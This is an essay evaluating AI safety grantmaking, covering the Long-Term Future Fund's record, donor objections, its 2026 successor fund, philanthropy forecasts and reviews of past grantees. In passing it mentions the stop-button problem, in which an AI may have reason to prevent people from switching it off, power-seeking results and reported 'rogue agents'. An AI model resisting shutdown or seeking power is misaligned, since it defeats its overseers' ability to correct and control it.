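Larks, who wrote an annual comparison of AI safety charities for donors, had a different objection to the LTFF's grants to organizations. Over a third of the fund's money in 2020 had gone to major organizations, which Larks found a bit disappointing. Individual donors can themselves evaluate a large organization that publicly asks for money. Many gave to the LTFF to reach small projects they could not find on their own, so they would have to treat its grants to large organizations as a mild "tax" to the extent that the fund chose different ones than they would have.

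If a third of a fund's money goes to organizations, a donor has to give $150 to get $100 to small projects. The other $50 is not wasted, and Larks agreed that the managers had thought these organizations were a good use of money. A donor who already supports the same organizations can offset this $50 by giving them $50 less directly. Larks gave to the fund again that year, knowing of no other practical way for small donors to support small projects.

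Another donor replied to Larks that the tax did not bother them. They were fine with the managers funding an established organization if it could use the money best, as long as a meaningful fraction went to projects the donor would not have heard of. Larks was not speaking for all donors, since some in the 2020 survey had wanted more grants to reputable institutions. Habryka had found an earlier version of the argument "reasonably compelling", but it was not his main reason for preferring small projects.

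I think this argument is about what a fund has promised its donors. It is a reason for managers to be clear about where the money goes, but it isn't evidence about whether $100,000 does more good at 80,000 Hours or split among three researchers. Jonas Vollmer, then head of EA Funds, considered opening a separate, more mainstream fund for donors who wanted to support familiar organizations. He expected much of its money to be interchangeable with Open Philanthropy's.

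Donors who want to fund unfamiliar projects must also accept that they can't check them easily. In the December 2020 discussion, a reader said that none of that year's grants looked obviously dumb, and that this might be a bad sign because the managers could be choosing grants that were easy to defend. Habryka agreed that there had been pressure toward lower-risk grants and thought it had greatly reduced the fund's expected value. Gleave was more comfortable explaining grants in public. He thought that accountability generally makes organizations work better, and that it is reasonable for donors to give less when they know much less than the managers.

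### Who makes small grants now

Large donors continued to neglect small projects well after 2020. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) reported in its 2024 appeal that most major funders still had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars. New funders were often short-lived, and they often had large minimums too. There had been serious talk of closing the LTFF in January 2022 and leaving its work to others, but many of the proposed replacements never appeared. The neglect was not complete, since a reader pointed out that Open Philanthropy made its own grants for early-career work and career changes.

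By 2026, other funders were running high-volume programs in technical AI safety, career changes, policy and field-building, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*. Lightcone Commons accepts individuals, companies and groups without charity status, and plans a funding round roughly every three months.

Other funders make some of the same kinds of grants. Longview Philanthropy's Frontier AI Fund can seed new organizations, and it supported 18 organizations between December 2024 and September 2025. That is about two a month, compared with the LTFF's 22 grants a month at its busiest. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, granted $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition for a public dashboard of AI test results. Although the grant was small, the recipient was already known, with 400 members and backing from the University of Edinburgh and the AI company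 Hugging Face.

It is harder to tell how far Coefficient Giving has moved. Its *Navigating Transformative AI* counts more than 570 grants. The average in 2025 was nearly $1.8 million, but that includes some very large grants, so many others could have been small. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood Research, an established AI safety group, received $36.6 million in November 2025, more than the LTFF paid out in nine years.

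On this evidence, a small fund can no longer assume that *r* is low just because an applicant wants $30,000. Large donors may still overlook people who fit no existing program or who need an answer between funding rounds. A manager can learn a lot by asking where else an applicant has applied and what happened.

### The Transformative AI Fund's bet

The LTFF's successor opened in August 2026 with a seed grant of about $1 million. EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* lists the usual grant size as $10,000 to $150,000. Individuals, new organizations and existing organizations with new projects can apply at any time. A full-time team under Lowe Lundin runs the fund, which should reduce the delays Bergal described, though the fund expects to be slower in its first months.

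EA Funds based its case in the launch post less on neglect than on a forecast that AI wealth will soon bring the field far more money than it has organizations to use. Large grants need organizations that can hire people and run projects, and somebody has to fund those organizations while they are still pilots. EA Funds admitted that it cannot create good founders, but thought more people would try if starting something did not mean months of uncertain fundraising. Whether a pilot happens often depends on a first grant of $25,000.

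The forecast comes from a May 2026 essay on the coming wave of philanthropy by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe. Ransohoff put the philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at roughly $370 billion. Giving away 10% of that would come to $37 billion a year, and the annual total could approach $100 billion if the companies' valuations doubled and donors gave faster. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, has used a figure of about $40 billion, but TNW describes this as essentially Ransohoff's model restated, so it adds little independent support.

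Both inputs are uncertain. In a July 2026 discussion in Asterisk, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, Berger called a 10% payout "not a crazy assumption" but stressed that everything depends on the value of two volatile companies. Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, noted that even the wealthy gave only about 1–1.5% a year in earlier booms. He also saw a case for a higher figure, because people who expect AI to bring abundance within a decade or two have good reason to give now.

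The payout rate makes a big difference. For illustration, the last column below assumes that a tenth of the money goes to AI safety.

| Paid out each year | Total per year | A tenth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (low end of Reich's range) | $3.7 billion | $0.37 billion |
| 5% (usual minimum for US private foundations) | $18.5 billion | $1.85 billion |
| 10% (Ransohoff) | $37 billion | $3.7 billion |

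The 1% row is probably too pessimistic, because Ransohoff's $370 billion is already meant for philanthropy, while Reich was describing the giving habits of rich people. The 2026 forecasts for Coefficient Giving, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation total about $1.6 billion for AI safety. The amount in the top row would increase that total by less than a quarter, which existing organizations could perhaps absorb at Gleave's growth rates. The amount in the bottom row would more than triple the total, and organizations growing at 30% a year take over four years to triple in size.

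An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) disputed the view in tech circles that existing nonprofits lack the talent and speed to use this much money. The writers, a technology entrepreneur and the head of a career-training charity, had American social services in mind. EA Funds' claim that organizations are the bottleneck is more believable in AI safety, which has far fewer established groups.

The forecast, if right, weakens the case for topping up organizations that large donors already support. A gift that mostly saves a large donor money is worth about *m*₂, which falls when donors have more money than good places to put it. But some of the new money will go to small grants, which raises *r* for those grants. EA Funds answers that organizations take time to build, so the first grants have to come before the large ones.

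That makes the timing risky, because new projects could finish their first grants with no funder ready to take over if AI shares fall or the donors hold on to their money. The field faced a similar problem after FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were major donors, collapsed in 2022. The LTFF got more applications just as money became scarcer.

The new fund will have only a modest effect on the supply of organizations unless it raises much more. At $40,000 each, $1 million pays for 25 grants, and EA Funds expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing. *Effective Altruism Funds*, Giving What We Can's guide for donors, lists the fund as not yet evaluated and does not include it among the recommended programs. EA Funds has asked donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports. The first is due before the end of 2026 and does not appear to have come out by early December.

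## What track records and past grants show

In a December 2021 comparison of AI safety charities, Larks, the donor who objected to the "tax", proposed that the newer an organization is, the more of its money should come from people who know it closely. As it matures, it builds up results that strangers can check, and less expert donors, who have more money in total, can take over, much as a startup moves from a few early investors to the stock market. Larks had a background in institutional investment and judged charities mainly by their past output. New groups do badly under that method, and Larks thought this was right for a donor with no close ties to them.

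Larks also warned about an approach many funders take, which is to look for a very clever person who understands the problem and back them. Larks saw merit in this but worried that it gives too much money to skilled talkers and the funder's friends. Larks thought even donors with close knowledge should give past results more weight. The rule and the warning are hard to follow together, because the people who know a new project best are often its founder's friends. Larks gave to the LTFF that year, relying on its managers for the close knowledge.

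### When a long shot is worth funding

Under hits-based giving, a funder accepts that most grants will achieve little because it expects a few successes to make up for the rest. Whether they do depends on what happens after the first grant.

Suppose a $50,000 grant does 1 unit of good at an established organization. At a new project, it has a 10% chance of doing 8 units and otherwise does nothing, for an average of 0.8 units. A donor who wants to do the most good on average should choose the established organization. The average already includes the chance of a large success, so higher variance alone is no reason to prefer the new project.

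Suppose a larger donor has $200,000 that would do 4 units of good elsewhere. If the new project succeeds and additional money earns the same return, the $200,000 would do 32 units of good there, a gain of 28. The first grant is then worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 28 = 3.6 units, and most of that comes from learning where to send the larger sum.

This assumes that reviewers always recognize a hit. If they spot only half of the hits and wrongly promote 20% of the failures, the first grant is worth

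0.8 + (0.1 × 0.5 × 28) − (0.9 × 0.2 × 4) = 0.8 + 1.4 − 0.72 = 1.48

where the last term counts the 4 units lost whenever a failure gets the $200,000. The new project still wins, even though more than three quarters of the projects that reviewers promote are failures. But if they promote half of the hits and half of the failures, which is no better than tossing a coin, the first grant is worth only 0.4. That is less than if nobody had followed up at all.

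The example favors the new project in one respect, since returns usually fall as a project grows. With the reviewers who spot half of the hits and promote 20% of the failures, the new project stays ahead only if later money produces more than 5.6 units per $50,000 at a hit. With perfect reviewers, the threshold falls to 1.5. So a small fund needs to know how often its grants succeed, how big the successes are, and whether anyone can recognize them in time.

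### Sempere's review of the early grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up what the people and groups that the LTFF funded in November 2018 and April 2019 had produced at least two years later. He searched briefly for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, consulted few other people, and compared what he found with what he thought the grant should have achieved.

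| Sempere's verdict | Money | Number of grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat expectations | $178,500 | 6 | $29,750 |
| Met expectations | $147,250 | 5 | $29,450 |
| Fell short of hopes | $80,000 | 3 | $26,667 |
| Failed | $110,000 | 3 | $36,667 |
| Too little information to judge | $287,900 | 6 | $47,983 |

He left out five more grants, worth $195,000, because he saw a conflict of interest. He put the success rate at 30–40%, which he found disappointing at first, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking about the right amount of risk. The table shows a slightly higher rate, with 11 of 23 grants doing at least as well as expected. If all six unclear cases had gone well, the figure would be 17 of 23.

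These numbers are not enough to decide between organizations and early-stage projects, because Sempere did not publish his verdicts on the two rounds' grants to MIRI, CFAR and Ought. CFAR's $150,000 grant, the biggest of the two rounds, is too large to fit in any of the first four rows' totals, since the top row already includes $39,000 for Robert Miles's videos. So Sempere either found very little information about the CFAR grant or did not evaluate it.

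The table also measures how well grants did against expectations, rather than how much good they did. A set of grants with one enormous success and 22 failures would look terrible in it, but could easily have done more good than any other set a fund made.

Sempere's most useful finding for a grantmaker is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. This supports Larks's emphasis on results, but Sempere's method may explain part of the pattern, because people who publish a lot before a grant are easier to find online afterward. He at first treated finding no work online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up on some of those grantees, he learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

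Like the LTFF, large donors have had a low rate of visible success with individuals. Larks scanned the publications of the doctoral students who won Open Philanthropy's AI fellowships in 2018 and 2019. Over half had published nothing relevant to AI safety from 2019 to 2021, and only two had co-written a paper that Larks considered highly relevant. This is a harsh test, because Open Philanthropy had not meant the fellowships to be only for safety work.

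### MIRI, CFAR and Ought after 2019

MIRI's later history shows that an organization with a long track record can still fail. In 2017 it began a new, mostly private research program to look for new foundations for AI systems that people could understand and control. In December 2019 it said that progress was steady but the concrete results were disappointing (MIRI, *2020 Updates and Strategy*, 2020). Four months later, the LTFF gave MIRI $100,000. At the end of 2020, MIRI (2020) reported that its executive director, Nate Soares, thought the program had "largely failed". Neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in the program to keep it as their main effort.

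The logical induction work that had impressed Habryka and Open Philanthropy was separate from the program that failed. MIRI continued some of its older mathematical research, and in the same update it named two new pieces of public theory as its most interesting of the year. The April 2019 grant was unrestricted, so nobody can say which research it paid for.

A shortage of money does not explain the failure. MIRI called its funding situation good and held no fundraiser that winter. MIRI (2024) later wrote that it had run no formal fundraiser since 2019 because it had received major support in 2020 and 2021 and had reduced its research plans. Since MIRI could go five years without a fundraiser, it would probably have managed without the $150,000 it got from the LTFF in April 2019 and April 2020. In hindsight, Habryka was right to suspect that an additional dollar to MIRI was worth less than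 earlier ones.

By 2024 MIRI was hiring for communications and for a technical governance team, which studies how governments could control AI development. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book on AI risk in September 2025. These changes complicate Habryka's argument that a project's staff, philosophy and choice of problem stay constant and can be used to predict what more money will do. MIRI's leaders and its problem stayed the same, but most of its activities changed. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI described itself as a group of people with shared concerns and intuitions, who should drop any old strategy that turns out to be wrong. Donors who trusted those people may be quite happy with what happened, but any who wanted more results like logical induction got much less than they had paid for.

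CFAR survived, which was the immediate purpose of the $150,000 it received in April 2019. But Habryka's doubts about its workshops were justified. CFAR largely stopped running them for the public after the pandemic began in 2020, and only started to pilot them again in 2025. LessWrong's survival may matter more. It depended on CFAR for operational support in 2019, and its team became Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind Habryka's new funding platform. LessWrong could presumably have found support elsewhere if CFAR had collapsed, so its survival is only partly due to the grant.

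Ought first tested its step-by-step approach to hard questions on people. Once language models were good enough, it used them instead in Elicit, a research assistant that finds and summarizes scientific papers. Elicit became a separate company in 2023 and raised $9 million from investors. Commercially, it is the clearest success of the three, but its effect on AI safety is less clear.

One of Ought's founders gave two reasons to think that its research tool, Elicit, helps reduce AI risk. The first is that training AI on many small steps that people can inspect may be safer than training it only on final results. This reason holds only if the step-by-step approach stays about as capable, since developers will otherwise not use it. The second is that a tool for careful research could improve decisions about AI policy. This reason holds only if Elicit helps people who work on reducing AI risk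 more than it helps those who add to it.

### Seven individuals from one round

A few famous grantees could make small grants look more effective than they are. A fairer sample is everyone the fund paid in its April 2019 round for their own time studying, researching or explaining AI risk. These seven people received $199,000 in total, compared with $250,000 for the three organizations. The sample excludes events, research assistants and forecasting tools such as Metaculus, now a well-known prediction platform.

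Alex Turner, a doctoral student, received $30,000 to spend less time teaching. Habryka liked that Turner reviewed mathematics textbooks in public and asked for criticism early. But he thought Turner's topic, ways to stop AI systems from having large side effects, was very unlikely to help with the core problems, and EA Funds quotes him as "mostly deferring to other researchers". Turner later proved, in a paper at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, that the best strategies for many goals tend to involve gaining power. He later worked at Google DeepMind. In this case, Habryka's judgment of Turner was a better guide than his opinion of the research.

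Robert Miles's videos averaged about 20,000 views before he received a $39,000 grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere estimated the cost at 7 cents a view, assuming one such grant a year, and thought that even 30 cents would be cheap. Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund does not deserve all of the credit. Sempere did not try to measure whether the videos led anyone to work on AI safety or donate to it, which matters most.

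Tegan McCaslin, who had just left AI Impacts, received $30,000 for independent research while looking for a suitable role. She was later the lead author of a 2024 Forecasting Research Institute report on finding informative questions about AI risk. Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study before a planned doctorate, and has since organized AI safety events and seminars. Habryka was less sure of this grant than of any other he recommended in the round, but one of his hopes was that it would strengthen the AI safety community in Montreal.

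The other three, Nikhil Kunapuli, Anand Srinivasan and David Girardo, received $30,000 each to clarify basic concepts in AI safety. Little public work seems to have come from these grants. Alex Zhu had recommended all three, partly because he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked with them. He disclosed that he had co-founded a company with Srinivasan. Researchers at MIRI were supposed to assess the quality of the work, but no assessments appear to be public.

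These are the kind of grants Larks warned about, and they account for 45% of the money in the sample. They may have produced good private work, as some of Sempere's silent grantees did. But a larger donor could not have used private work to decide whom to fund next, so the follow-on term from the invented example is close to zero for these grants.

Two of the seven, Turner and Miles, look like clear successes, and both had a public record before the fund paid them. That is a respectable result for $199,000. It supports paying people who have already done some of the work unpaid, rather than backing unknown people in general. This policy would miss people who cannot afford to work without pay.

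The Long-Term Future Fund changed its methods after Zhu left in early 2020. It looked for managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety so that it could evaluate grants in that field more carefully (Long-Term Future Fund, 2020). Its record from 2019 is therefore only a rough guide to its later grants. Those are also harder to check because grantees no longer had to appear in public reports, as Bergal and colleagues announced in 2021.

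### The video game grant

The most heavily criticized of the later grants was $100,000 to a company, Lone Pine Games. The LTFF made the grant in July 2022 to develop and market a video game about the "stop button problem", which is that an AI system with a goal may have a reason to prevent people from switching it off. Almost two years later, the forum post *Review of past grants* reported no sign of the game online. The company's only release was a city-building game from 2020, which it had since abandoned. The critic wrote that many other grants were even worse, but did not name them, and called for a thorough evaluation of the fund's record.

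Habryka, the main evaluator, agreed that the grant was bad in retrospect and said he probably would not make it again. He also called this the default outcome for early-stage entrepreneurial projects, and pointed out that $100,000 pays a competent software engineer for only two to five months at market rates. The decision is easier to understand because the grant dated from the peak of FTX's giving, when good opportunities were hard to find and a weaker project could clear the bar.

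The fund's reply on oversight was more worrying. Grantees sent progress reports every six months, but the LTFF had not divided this payment into stages. Tying payments to concrete results could double the time it takes to evaluate an application. The fund was also reluctant to demand money back unless it had agreed beforehand with the grantee what counted as satisfactory progress. It believed the developer had put in the promised hours. Such light oversight may be sensible for a $30,000 grant, but this one was $100,000, twice what MIRI received in April 2019. Paying half of it after a working prototype would have limited the loss.

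Even a finished game might have been hard to judge. One commenter said that a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips had more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days but no traceable long-term effect. Habryka replied that he knew several people who had discovered ideas about AI safety through it, and guessed that it had been worth more than $100,000. Reviewers deciding whom to promote will often face the same difficulty with much less information.

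Another commenter proposed spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator. For a fund with $1 million a year, that would be $60,000 every three years. In the invented example, replacing the coin-tossing reviewers with the better ones adds 1.08 units per first grant. That is as much good as $54,000 would do at the established organization. The real gain would surely be smaller, and an evaluation helps only if it changes later decisions. But a fund that relies on its successes to justify its failures should want to know whether it can recognize successes. Habryka said better public retrospectives would be among his top priorities if he had more time.

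### What would have happened anyway

None of these histories shows what a grant changed. Turner was already in a doctoral program and earning a salary for teaching, so he would probably have done some of the same research without the LTFF. Miles was making videos before the fund paid him. Direct testimony is rare, but there is some for Kocherga, a Moscow community center that received $50,000. Its organizer told Sempere that the grant had kept it open until 2020, when it became financially independent. But in its 2019 report, the fund had described the center as largely self-sufficient for four years, and the organizer had an obvious reason to speak well of the grant.

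Grants to large organizations are harder to connect with results. MIRI's research program would have failed with or without $50,000 from the LTFF, so its failure is hardly evidence that the grant was a mistake. If it had succeeded, the fund could not have taken much credit either. A grant that pays for a whole project is easier to connect with a result, although another donor might have paid for the project instead.

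A fund could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed its cutoff and comparing them with those who narrowly cleared it. The two groups should be similar in most other ways, and the LTFF's numerical scores would have made them easy to find. Even this comparison would need care, because some rejected applicants find money elsewhere, as did the two that CEA did not approve in April 2019.
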